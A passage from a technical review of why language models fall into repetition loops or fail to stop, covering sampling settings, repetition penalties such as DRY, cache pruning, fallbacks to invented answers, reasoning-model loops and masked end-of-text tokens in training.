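At a temperature of 1 with no truncation, the same counts fell to 24 for Qwen and zero for Llama. Temperature has this effect because a token's probability is proportional to e^(logit/T), where T is the temperature and the *logit* is the score the model gives that token. If the loop token's logit is 6 higher than another token's, the other token is e⁻⁶, or 0.25%, as probable as the loop token at a temperature of 1. It is 5% as probable at a temperature of 2, and 0.0006% as probable at 0.5.

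Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured this gap inside loops in GPT-2 and Pythia. It grew with each copy and then levelled off. With a steady gap and one close rival per copy, the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving N more copies is roughly

T ≈ gap / ln(N / ln 2)

For a gap of 6, this gives a temperature of 1.40 for 50 copies and 0.91 for 500. The longer text needs a lower temperature because it gives the model more chances to leave the loop. With only one rival token, top-p at 0.9 would exclude that rival at temperatures up to 2.73, so the model could not leave the loop at that position.

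That last figure assumes that the program applies temperature before top-p, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does by default. In that order, lowering the temperature to 0.7 makes positions lock more easily, because a loop token needs a probability of only about 0.82 in the model's original distribution. By default, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, applies top-p first, so temperature has no effect on which positions lock.

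A temperature high enough to end a loop can also spoil the rest of the text. Farid found that GPT-2 and Pythia wrote coherently only in a narrow band of temperatures, and for some prompts at no temperature. Raising the temperature when a loop began, deleting the text back to the loop's start, and adjusting the temperature continuously all removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the text the model is reading keeps it looping, and changing the temperature leaves that text in place. This explanation fits deletion less well, because deletion removes the repeated text, but it could still hold if the text before the loop tends to lead back into it.

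In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) call temperature a stopgap for a related reason. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses remained much longer than the large one's. On this account, randomness gets a model out of the loop, but the model still hasn't learned the next step of the solution well. In one case, the researchers gave QwQ-32B the small model's text from just before a loop, and it made substantial progress without getting stuck, even with greedy decoding.

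### Penalties with and without a ceiling

Many samplers offer a penalty that lowers the logits of tokens already in the text. Subtracting d from a token's logit divides its odds by eᵈ. A loop token with probability 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, and top-p 0.9 excludes every other token until those odds fall below 9 to 1.

- A penalty of 2 reduces the odds to 13.4 to 1, or a probability of 93.1%, so the position stays locked.
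- A penalty of 3 reduces them to 4.9 to 1, or 83.1%, so at least one other token becomes available.

This assumes that the sampler doesn't penalise the rivals. If they have all appeared in the text too and lose the same amount, the odds remain 99 to 1.

A fixed penalty only raises the threshold probability at which a loop locks. Chen and Wang calculate that penalties of 1, 2 and 3 raise it to 0.961, 0.985 and 0.9945. If repetition pushes every token in the loop past the new threshold, the loop locks again. A penalty that keeps growing with each copy will eventually break the loop, as long as tokens that haven't appeared yet keep some minimum share of the probability.

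A *presence penalty* subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already occurred, however often. A *frequency penalty* subtracts an amount for each occurrence, so it can keep growing, but only if the program counts over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts over the last 64 tokens. In a loop of 16 tokens, a token that occurs once per copy appears four times in that window. With a frequency penalty of 0.5, the total subtracted for that token therefore never exceeds 2, which is too little in the example above.

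The table shows how many repeated passages stayed locked throughout the last ten repetitions that Chen and Wang measured. They combined all the penalties with top-p 0.9. Gemma-2-2B has its own column because it behaved differently from the other ten models.

| Sampler | Ten models | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 88–100% | 71% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 91–100% | 85% |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 77–100% | 19% |
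| Frequency penalty of 0.5, last 64 tokens | 56–99% | 15% |
| Mild multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 31–99% | 7% |
| Strong multiplicative penalty, last 64 tokens | 0–35% | 0 |
| Frequency penalty, whole text | 0 | 0 |

The frequency penalty over the whole text did best, but it also penalises commas and common words every time they occur. On the structured prompts, a frequency penalty of only 0.1 over 4,096 tokens cut the number of Llama's loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7, but it also reduced the average share of requested items that Llama produced from 66% to 43%.

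### The arbitrary zero in the usual repetition penalty

The multiplicative penalty, which most software calls the repetition penalty, divides a repeated token's logit by a number such as 1.3 if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number if it is negative. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, points out that the zero in this rule is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the penalty a great deal. At a setting of 1.3, a token with a logit of 10 drops by 2.3, to 7.7. If every logit were 12 lower, the same token would drop by only 0.6, from −2 to −2.6.

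To test this, Hollows ran five models twice, adding 5 to every logit in one run and subtracting 5 in the other. At a setting of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of the tokens chosen by greedy decoding differed between the two runs. With a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount, none did. So knowing that a setting works well for one model is little help in predicting how it will affect another.

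The penalty also damages text that needs repetition, such as JSON, which uses the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. If the correct token has already appeared and has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.3 puts a rival that hasn't appeared ahead of it when the gap between their logits is less than 4.6. At 1.1, the gap has to be less than 1.8. When Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON that followed 200 real-world specifications, valid output fell from 97% without a penalty to 95.5% at 1.1, the default in Ollama (another program for running open models), and to 23% at 1.3.

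### DRY and the loops it misses

A sampler called DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published it in 2024, and several programs, including llama.cpp, adopted it. For each candidate token, DRY looks for the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurred earlier, followed by that token. If the match has n tokens and n is at least 2, the default settings subtract

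0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻²

from the token's logit. For example, take a text that runs "Nobody complained about the cold. Nobody complained about the". If each word is one token, its last four tokens match an earlier stretch that " cold" followed, so " cold" loses 2.45. After a match of ten tokens, it would lose about 70, which all but rules it out.

Headings, speakers' names and table rows repeat for good reasons, so DRY also has *sequence breakers*. By default these are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend across a breaker, and DRY never penalises the breakers themselves.

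*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared DRY with other methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The chosen token extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens at 12.4% of steps with no penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. A control that changed randomly chosen tokens equally often left the rate at 12.1%, so matching repeated sequences matters. In a blind comparison of 600 pairs of texts, human judges preferred DRY's text for avoiding loops 48% of the time and the unpenalised text 7% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

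DRY's breakers seem worth having. Without them, DRY suppressed slightly more repetition in structured text, but the share of steps at which it penalised a token the format required rose from 1.2% to 28.4%. However, the main tests are weak evidence about persistent loops. They used pure sampling, under which text doesn't get stuck in a loop, and they stopped after 256 tokens, which is too short to show whether a loop would run for thousands.

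Chen and Wang show that the breakers also cap the penalty. If a loop's longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, no match can exceed g − 1 tokens, however many times the loop repeats. The penalty is therefore at most 0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³, which is 4.3 for a stretch of six tokens and 13.1 for eight. A loop that repeats the line "Status: late" gets no penalty if each word is a single token, because the colon or the line break interrupts every match before it reaches two tokens.

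To check this, they inserted a colon at regular intervals into repeated sentences and looked only at those that locked under top-p. With a colon after every four tokens, 94% stayed locked under DRY, compared with 61% for every six tokens and 0.2% for every eight. When they inserted semicolons, which aren't breakers, none stayed locked. The results also held when models wrote freely. Across six models, 199 loops occurred under DRY, and none had a stretch of more than seven tokens without a breaker.

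This matters because breakers are most common in the kind of text that loops most. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B looped far more often on structured prompts than on prose, and three other models had loop rates of 1% to 34% on structured prompts. DRY removed all of Llama's prose loops, while Qwen had no prose loops even without it. DRY should therefore help more when continuing ordinary prose than when continuing a log file. Fiction with short lines of dialogue may be an exception, since most of the hand-written or Wikipedia passages that stayed locked under DRY were lines of dialogue.

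### What the remedies cost

Chen and Wang's solution counts copies as well as measuring the length of a match. When the last 24 tokens have occurred before, their *count term* checks how often each candidate token followed them. It subtracts 0.8 after two occurrences, and this penalty triples with each further one, reaching about 65 after six. It ignores breakers. They tested it both as an addition to DRY, a combination they call DRY-C, and as a replacement for DRY's penalty on long matches. Each cell of the table gives the result for Qwen3-4B first and Llama-3.1-8B second.

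| Test | Default sampler | DRY | DRY-C | Count term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops reaching the limit, out of 360 | 59 / 54 | 31 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Requested items produced | 34% / 66% | 41% / 72% | 38% / 73% | 36% / 67% |
| Valid JSON | 27% / 13% | 31% / 27% | 31% / 22% | 44% / 27% |
| MATH-500 problems solved | 83% / 50% | 69% / 39% | 69% / 39% | 83% / 49% |
| Requested copying done correctly, out of 160 | 126 / 120 | 29 / 17 | 18 / 10 | 76 / 62 |

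The JSON figures come from only 45 outputs per cell, so small differences mean little. The drop in mathematics is much clearer. DRY lowered Qwen's score by 14 percentage points and Llama's by 11 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 2.5 and 5.1 points respectively on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Mathematical working has to reuse expressions, and DRY penalises repeats of only a few tokens. In one solution, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer.

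Weidmann and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems without DRY and 92.0% with it. Their model was much larger than Chen and Wang's, and GSM8K is easier than MATH-500. They also had DRY search only the last 1,024 tokens for matches, whereas Chen and Wang used 4,096. When Chen and Wang shortened the range to 1,024, Qwen regained 5 of the 14 points it had lost on MATH-500, but the score of their smaller Llama model hardly changed. The range therefore explains part of the disagreement for Qwen, and the rest probably comes from model size and problem difficulty.

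Samplers that suppress loops do the most harm to repetition the user asked for. When a user asks for a sentence five times, a sampler that uses only the tokens cannot distinguish the fifth copy from a loop. In tasks that required a fixed note in every record, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies, which avoided the match but made the copies wrong. The count term alone recovers about half of the copying that DRY loses. Allowing more copies before it acts would help, but would also let more loops run.

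When a sampler blocks exact copies, the model can produce near-copies instead. After Chen and Wang added the count term to DRY, the share of structured outputs with no exact loop but mostly near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2% for Qwen and from 17.8% to 19.7% for Llama. The share with either kind of repetition still fell, from 21.1% to 14.4% for Qwen and from 26.9% to 21.4% for Llama.

### Removing the loop from the model's memory

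Changing the sampler leaves the repeated text in the model's context. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead stops the model from attending to most of it. Programs that run language models store the internal results for earlier tokens in a key–value cache so that attention heads can reuse them. Inside a loop, some heads concentrate on the latest copies of the repeated text. Some programs save memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention, which would tend to keep the copies and discard the more varied text before them.

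LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well and a long run of near-certain predictions. When several signs persist, it removes the repeated tail from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the rest and a little recent text. On prompts designed to cause loops, with greedy decoding, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in 93.5% to 100% of cases under the usual ways of managing the cache. LoopGuard reduced this to between 1.3% and 2.7%. The timing mattered, because pruning the cache regularly instead of waiting for a loop still left a loop rate of 79.8%.

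In those figures, an output counts as a loop only if it ran almost to the 2,500-token limit. LoopGuard typically intervened three to five times per text, which suggests that the models often began repeating themselves again afterwards. On a test of questions about long documents, scores were slightly higher with LoopGuard than with the full cache. It is less clear whether LoopGuard helps ordinary continuations, because the two models were very small and some of the prompts were explicit requests for endless cycles of drafting and correction.

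### Entering a loop and staying in it

Repetition also gets worse when developers *prune* a model, removing some of its parameters so that it takes less computation to run. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave a Llama model 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles and sampled with top-p 0.9. Repeated text dominated 5.9% of the continuations before pruning and 12.4% or 15.4% afterwards, depending on the pruning method. With greedy decoding, the rate rose from 26.6% to over 63%.

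They separate the chance R of entering a loop from the chance ρ of staying in it at each step. If a text counts as repetitive only after ℓ steps inside a loop, then

P(repetitive text) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

where ρ is the highest chance of staying at any point in the loop. Suppose R is 20%, ρ is 0.99 and ℓ is 100. The upper limit is then 7.3%. Halving the chance of entry halves it, but lowering ρ to 0.95 reduces it to 0.12%. Under top-p sampling, ρ depends on how much probability the tokens that lead out of the loop have within the set the sampler keeps. Lowering it therefore means getting more of those tokens into the set, or raising their share. In a lock they have no share at all, and ρ is 1.

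Lee and colleagues also tested whether a small change at the start of a loop could prevent it. They found where each loop began in the unpruned model's output, replaced its first two tokens with other likely ones and let the model continue. The rate of repetitive texts fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding. The greedy result is better evidence because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the change, while a second random attempt would have avoided many loops anyway. A sampler can't apply this remedy directly, because the start of a loop can't be identified until the loop has repeated.

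RePAIR trains a pruned model to avoid loops. It collects texts in which the pruned model looped, goes back to just before the loop and has the original, unpruned model write a different continuation. It then trains the pruned model to give the new continuation a higher probability than the loop. FOCUS trains the pruned model to match the original's probabilities, with extra weight on tokens about which the original is confident. This is meant to keep unlikely tokens from starting a loop. For a pruned Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods together reduced repetitive continuations to 0.57%, compared with 7.3% when the researchers trained it to match the original without the extra weighting. The model also became slightly worse at predicting human text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.1.

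## Lists and self-checks that continue after the content is gone

The loops in the previous section mostly repeat exact text. In a soft loop, such as the list of boats in the ferry example, the repeated part may be a single word, and rising line numbers can make every line different. A long correct list also has short lines and rising numbers, so it can look much the same at a glance, but each entry adds something. To tell the two apart, a reader has to compare the entries with each other and, if some may be invented, with the facts.

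### Forty-one entries for one constellation

Lazaridis and colleagues asked four Gemma 4 models to list all 88 modern constellations alphabetically, by Latin name only. In one failure, the smallest model, E2B, gave 47 mostly correct entries, ending with Virgo, then listed Volans for entries 48 through 88.

The list may have collapsed at Virgo because few names were left in alphabetical order. Virgo is number 86 in the full list, and only Volans and Vulpecula come after it. The model had skipped about 40 names, so it reached the end of the alphabet with 41 numbers still to fill. Going back for the missing names would have broken the order, and stopping would have left the list short.

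The researchers ran each of eight list prompts eight times with "thinking" (written working before the answer) and eight times without it. Their software flagged 51 of the 512 outputs as loops. All 51 came from three prompts, which asked for the constellations and for the episodes of the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*. Without thinking, E2B looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations, and the next larger model, E4B, looped just as often on *Firefly*. None of the models looped on US presidents, EU member states or the 151 original Pokémon. Length alone doesn't explain the loops, since *Firefly* has only 14 episodes.

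The software checks for lines with the same content and for a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. Human reviewers judged 44 of 81 test outputs repetitive. The software found 36 of these and wrongly flagged five others. It missed long repeated blocks and blocks whose wording changed slightly between copies.

Most of the false alarms came from lines where a model checked its work. The largest model, 31B, sometimes wrote "W: (none), X: (none), Y: (none), Z: (none)" while thinking, to confirm that no constellations were left, and then gave a complete list. The software counted this as a soft loop. With thinking, 31B had 13 flagged outputs out of 64, five of which were soft loops on the constellations, so its true rate may be closer to 8 in 64.

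### Repetition as a fallback

A model that has run out of constellations could also stop or make some up. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues argue that repetition, degenerate text and invented facts are all *fallbacks*, which models produce when they lack the knowledge to continue correctly. They rank repetition as the simplest fallback, degenerate text next, and plausible invented facts as the most complex. Degenerate text includes rephrased earlier statements and patterns filled in with small variations.

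Their main experiment was a text continuation task, mostly with base models and greedy decoding. They wrote 95 list openings with more slots than true answers, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by "1." for the first entry. The rings have five colours, so 20 slots have no correct answer. In another set of 100 openings, they replaced the subjects with invented ones. One began a list of 25 manga drawn by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist, so any answer would be wrong.

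They labelled each entry as correct or invented the first time it appeared and as a repetition after that. By this rule, 40 of the 41 entries for Volans would be repetitions, even though their numbers differ. In one example, a model had to list 25 planets in the solar system. It gave the eight planets, then Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno, which are real but not planets, and filled the other 12 slots by repeating the last four names. Lazaridis and colleagues' software would not detect this soft loop, because the numbers change and no name appears four times in a row.

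The results varied with the strength of the model:

- **Size.** On the invented subjects, the share of made-up answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while repetition fell. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. The trend didn't depend on asking for 25 entries. When the openings gave no number, average repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models got larger, and inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2.
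- **Training.** After 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With more training, it produced more correct answers and more invented ones.
- **Instruction training.** Most chat models repeated less and invented more than the base models they came from. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception, because it often stopped early or changed the topic.

Raising the temperature, like using a stronger model, made Pythia-12B repeat itself less but invent more. It also gave fewer correct answers. This is another drawback of the sampling remedies in the previous section, since a reader can spot a repeated entry more easily than a false one. Nearly all the chat models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they ran out.

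Ivgi and colleagues found the same order within single outputs, where correct entries usually came first, then invented ones, then repetitions. This order differed significantly from random in every combination of model and dataset (p < 10⁻⁸).

That test is weaker than it looks, because part of the order follows from the labels. An entry counts as a repetition only if it has appeared before, so a real list can never start with one, although a randomly shuffled list of labels can. Repetitions also become more common as a list goes on if its names come from a limited supply. If someone draws from a hat with 13 names and puts each name back, the second draw is a repeat 8% of the time and the 25th 85% of the time. The finding that models gave true answers before false ones is more informative, because the labels don't require that order.

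The evidence for degenerate text as a middle stage is also thinner, because the list experiments didn't count it separately. The researchers instead studied biographies, dividing the number of distinct tokens by the length of the text. Wikipedia entries of up to 512 tokens typically scored 0.7 to 0.8, while those by weaker models fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B began with her real films, invented details about her parents, listed the films again in different words and finally repeated whole sentences. The measurements show a gradual decline, but the evidence that degenerate text comes between invention and exact repetition is mainly examples like this one.

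### What replaces repetition when it is blocked

If models repeat themselves because they have nothing correct to add, blocking the repetition should lead to some other failure. Lazaridis and colleagues tested something close to this by permanently editing the parameters of the Gemma models. They looked for *neurons*, small units within a layer, whose activity made a loop's next token more or less likely, then switched them off, strengthened them or reversed their effect. The 26B model does much of its processing in subnetworks called experts, so in that model they disabled experts instead.

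They chose the edits using the eight original prompts, then tested the edits on six other prompts with new random seeds. Four of the six were rewordings of original prompts, and two were new. Each model produced 96 outputs before its edit and 96 after.

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
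| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| All four | | 46 of 384 | 12 of 384 |

All these loops occurred on the four reworded prompts. The new prompts, which asked for the US states and the 118 chemical elements, produced none before or after the edits, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends to other tasks. The edit to E4B clearly beat five random edits of the same size, but the edit to 26B did not.

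The single neuron in the paper's title is in E2B. Reversing it removed all 13 loops on the original prompts but reduced loops on the test prompts only from six to four, and three of those four were new. When the researchers instead switched off the three neurons that most promoted the loop, four outputs still looped, on various constellations. The loop seems to depend little on Volans itself, since the model can fill the list with other names.

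Fewer loops didn't make the lists more complete. On test prompts with a fixed set of answers, E4B, 26B and 31B gave about the same share of the required items as before, while E2B's share fell from 80% to 70%.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the two smaller models almost always finished their answers, but the larger ones often didn't. The next table covers the three prompts that caused the most trouble, with thinking on and 48 outputs per row.

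| Model | Looped to the limit | Kept correcting itself to the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced loops, but fewer outputs finished. Most failures were now endless self-correction, in which a model spends thousands of tokens on one uncertain fact, such as the title of an episode of *The Wire*. One output from 31B reads "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", then continues the same way. The edit to 31B also made useful checking less common. At the 4,000-token limit, the original model checked the alphabet and completed the constellation list in five of eight attempts, while the edited model did so in one.

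Training against loops had a similar limitation. The researchers used a method from the company Liquid AI to train Qwen3.5-4B to choose other continuations at the point where a loop would begin. Before training, 181 of the model's 400 outputs contained loops. The trained model produced no loops on the same prompts, but it still ran to the token limit in 113 of those 181 cases.

These results support Ivgi and colleagues' view that suppressing one failure often produces another. The models looped on hard-to-recall episode titles but not on US presidents, which also fits their account. Lazaridis and colleagues likewise suspect that missing knowledge leads to the endless self-correction, but their experiments don't establish the cause.

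Two other results fit the account less well. In the first set of tests, all 13 of E2B's loops were soft, while all ten of 26B's were verbatim. If verbatim repetition is the simplest fallback, the smaller model should have been more prone to it. The comparison is rough, because the two models looped on different prompts.

With a strong repetition penalty of 1.30, 22 of E4B's 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained invented names or broken syntax. For example, after using `writeln!`, a standard Rust command for printing a line, the model switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist. E4B made no such errors at 1.15 or without a penalty, and 31B made none even at 1.30. E4B had already used the correct command, so this error came from the sampler rather than a lack of knowledge.

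### Why reasoning models loop

Better training data made loops less common in chat models, but they are common again in reasoning models, at least at low temperatures. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models built on Qwen and Phi-4 looped heavily on competition mathematics, while some chat models from the same families barely looped. Reasoning models learn from long solutions that often restate facts, go back a step or start again, and any of these can return the text to an earlier point.

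Smaller models looped more. With greedy decoding, three Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76%, 49% and 37% of responses, in order of increasing size. Harder problems also led to more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which imperfect learning leads to loops. In the first, a step that makes progress is hard to learn, while a step that leads back is easy. Suppose that at some point the training solutions make progress with probability 1 − p and restate a known fact with probability p. The right next step is one of n possibilities, depending on the problem, and the model can't tell which. The best it can do is to give each of them a probability of

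(1 − p) / n

Greedy decoding restates a fact whenever restating it is more likely than any single next step. If the probability of restating is 30% and five next steps are equally likely, each step gets 14%, so the model restates the fact even though the training solutions moved on 70% of the time. If the restatement leads back to the same decision, the model can repeat it indefinitely.

To test this, they trained small transformers to find a route through a network that branches at one junction. The training routes moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. With five long branches, the model didn't learn which one led to the goal, and with greedy decoding it often went back and forth between the start and the junction. With shorter branches, it learned the right choice and rarely looped.

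The second mechanism involves much smaller errors. In another version of the task, the training routes picked one of five branches at random, so each should have had a probability of 20%. The model's probabilities were slightly uneven and tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop, and the model reached the goal only 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at every higher temperature tested. The model copying its own earlier choices can't fully explain this, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding never chose it.

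How well temperature works depends on which mechanism is responsible. When the errors were small, routes at a temperature of 1 were about as long as a perfect learner's (29.6 steps against 29.9). In a version of the harder task, they averaged 67.4 steps against the perfect learner's 24.6, because the model still gave too little probability to the right branch.

These networks are far simpler than real reasoning. The researchers retrained some of the models after finding that they had mishandled padding tokens, but the main conclusions held. The mathematics problem mentioned earlier provides some direct evidence. OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that the letters in each pair were in alphabetical order, while QwQ-32B continued the small model's text without getting stuck. The researchers also generated 50 continuations of that text from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, which they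 used as a judge, found a key insight in one of the small model's continuations and in 34 of QwQ-32B's.

In this explanation, as in that of Ivgi and colleagues, a model repeats itself because it hasn't learned what should come next. But the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer and then kept repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" instead of finishing the response.

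### Hundreds of concepts in one sentence

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models' responses reach 20,000 tokens when the prompts are short, meaningless strings of characters from many writing systems. One response from Qwen3.5-9B contained the line "Wait, I'll check if I should mention that I can write code. No. Okay." The model repeated this check for more than 370 concepts, including stories, poems, dragons, unicorns, faith, death and parts of the body, before the response reached the limit.

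Unlike the Volans list, where every entry was the same, the entries here are all different, but every check has the same result and none brings the response closer to an end. This is perhaps better described as a runaway list than as a soft loop, because the entries themselves don't collapse into repetition.

A search for exact repeats would miss it, since one word changes each time. Eshra and colleagues use a more flexible repetition score:

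1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄

D₂ is the share of two-token sequences in the response that are distinct, and D₃ and D₄ are the same shares for three- and four-token sequences. Suppose the sentence and its short answers take up 19 tokens, and only one token changes with each copy. Each new copy then adds only two new pairs, three new triples and four new sequences of four. Over a long response, the score approaches 1 − (2/19 × 3/19 × 4/19), or 0.997, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.99. A similar response in which the answers also varied scored 0.9899, just below the threshold, although it also ran to the limit.

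On the same set of strings, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.4% for Qwen3-14B, 38.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Two leading closed models from earlier in 2026 also reached that limit occasionally at high reasoning settings, with estimates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In those cases, GPT-5.4 usually used the whole limit on hidden reasoning, so we can't tell from its visible output whether it was repeating itself. These figures don't measure how often ordinary requests cause the problem, because the test strings were 40 tokens of random symbols, which few people send to a model.

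Some of the responses described the problem. One from GPT-OSS-20B included "Wait, I'm repeating" and "Wait, I'm stuck", then continued in the same way for about 19,000 more tokens. In another, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a polite request for the user to send the text again and labelled it final. It then shortened the wording, added "How can I help?", labelled the result final again and repeated these steps until it reached the limit. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this loop, because the response already contained a suitable answer that needed no further recall.

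## Missed endings and formats the prefix did not call for

The polite request was complete after a sentence or two, but Qwen3.5-9B kept revising it instead of ending the text. A language model ends a text by predicting an end token. Training can fail to teach this prediction, and further training can undo it.

### How a model learns to end a text

Suppose a training sequence contains the last lines of a memoir, then the end-of-text token, then the first lines of a recipe. The model makes a prediction at every position. At the memoir's final full stop, the correct next token is the end-of-text token. Developers measure how wrong the predictions are with a quantity called the *loss*:

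loss = −Σₜ mₜ ln P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. The factor mₜ is 1 if the developers count that token and 0 if they *mask* it, or leave it out of the sum. If the model gave the memoir's ending a probability of 1%, that position adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.7 at 50%. Training lowers the total, so over many documents the model learns which texts look finished.

Masking the end-of-text token can also make a model that already stopped in the right places lose that ability. At every position where the text continues, the token is a wrong answer, and training lowers its score in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Real endings normally raise the score again, but if developers mask them, training only lowers it.

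### Right answers with a web page attached

This seems to have happened at the Chinese company Baidu, in a case that Li, Yuan and Xu describe in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026). They continued training a partly trained model on another 200 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BBH, a set of 6,511 difficult reasoning questions.

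The researchers used the 5,545 questions that have a fixed set of possible answers to check whether the model had become worse at reasoning. The model reached the right answer more often than before, but kept writing after it. For example, when asked whether giving a man the wrong drug had caused his death, it correctly answered "Yes." and then immediately wrote the address and heading of a forum post about calculating expected returns.

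BBH usually requires an exact match, so the extra text turned a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy on these questions is the product of the first two rows of this table:

| | Before the extra training | After it, endings masked | After it, endings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response begins with the right answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Scorer accepts such a response | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |
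| Accuracy | 50.30% | 25.86% | 69.09% |
| Median length of the answer scored | 3 characters | 96 characters | 3 characters |

About 60% of the unwanted passages began with a marker that opened every web document in Baidu's training data, so Li and colleagues at Baidu inspected how the training handled document boundaries. The end-of-text tokens were all in the right places and made up 0.1% of the data, but the training code masked them. At that rate, the model processed some 200 million endings without learning to predict any of them. It presumably still learned that the marker for a new web page often follows an ending, which may be why it skipped the ending and began a web page.

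The researchers then repeated the training with the same data and settings, but included the end-of-text token in the loss. The BBH score rose to 66.44, well above its starting value. The share of responses that began with the right answer hardly changed, so the repair affected stopping rather than reasoning. The score on HumanEval, which tests whether a model's code works, rose from 32.32 to 42.07, while most other scores moved by less than a point. The experiment covers one model with one run per setting, but the two runs differed in only one respect. The share of right answers followed by more text fell from 62.66% to 0.31%, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance.

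### Stopping too late and too early

Developers can make the same mistake while fine-tuning a model on short examples. Programs often add padding tokens to make the examples in a batch the same length, then mask them. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns against using the end-of-text token as padding. The program would then mask the real endings too, and the model would never learn when to stop.

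Training a model to predict all the padding causes the opposite problem, which is stopping too early. *BackPlay* (2026) describes this in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Its developers padded every example to a fixed length with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict them. Most examples were much shorter than the fixed length, so the model saw far too many end-of-text tokens. Training it on only the first 16 after each response solved the problem.

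Between these extremes, developers can adjust how much weight the end-of-text token gets in training. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) tests this on a model that writes medical reports from X-ray images. Methods that improved the content of the reports did not teach the model where to stop, and the model gave the end-of-text token little probability even where the doctor's report ended. When the researchers added that token to the training, its probability peaked clearly there. Giving the token extra weight reduced overruns further, but also made some reports end too soon.

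A model can also learn to stop for the wrong reason. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a study of image captions, recounts an experiment with an artificial language of nested brackets. Models trained without an end-of-text token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than any in their training data. Those trained with the token seemed to have learned to count, and kept to the lengths in their training data. If language models do something similar with ordinary prose, a continuation might stop because it has reached a typical length, even if the story isn't over.

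### How often models fail to stop

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) generated 10,000 texts for each combination of model and task and recorded how many reached 4,000 tokens without ending. The table gives their results for three base models.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 3.13% | 1.74% | 1.19% |
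| Writing a story | 0.05% | 3.25% | 0.66% |
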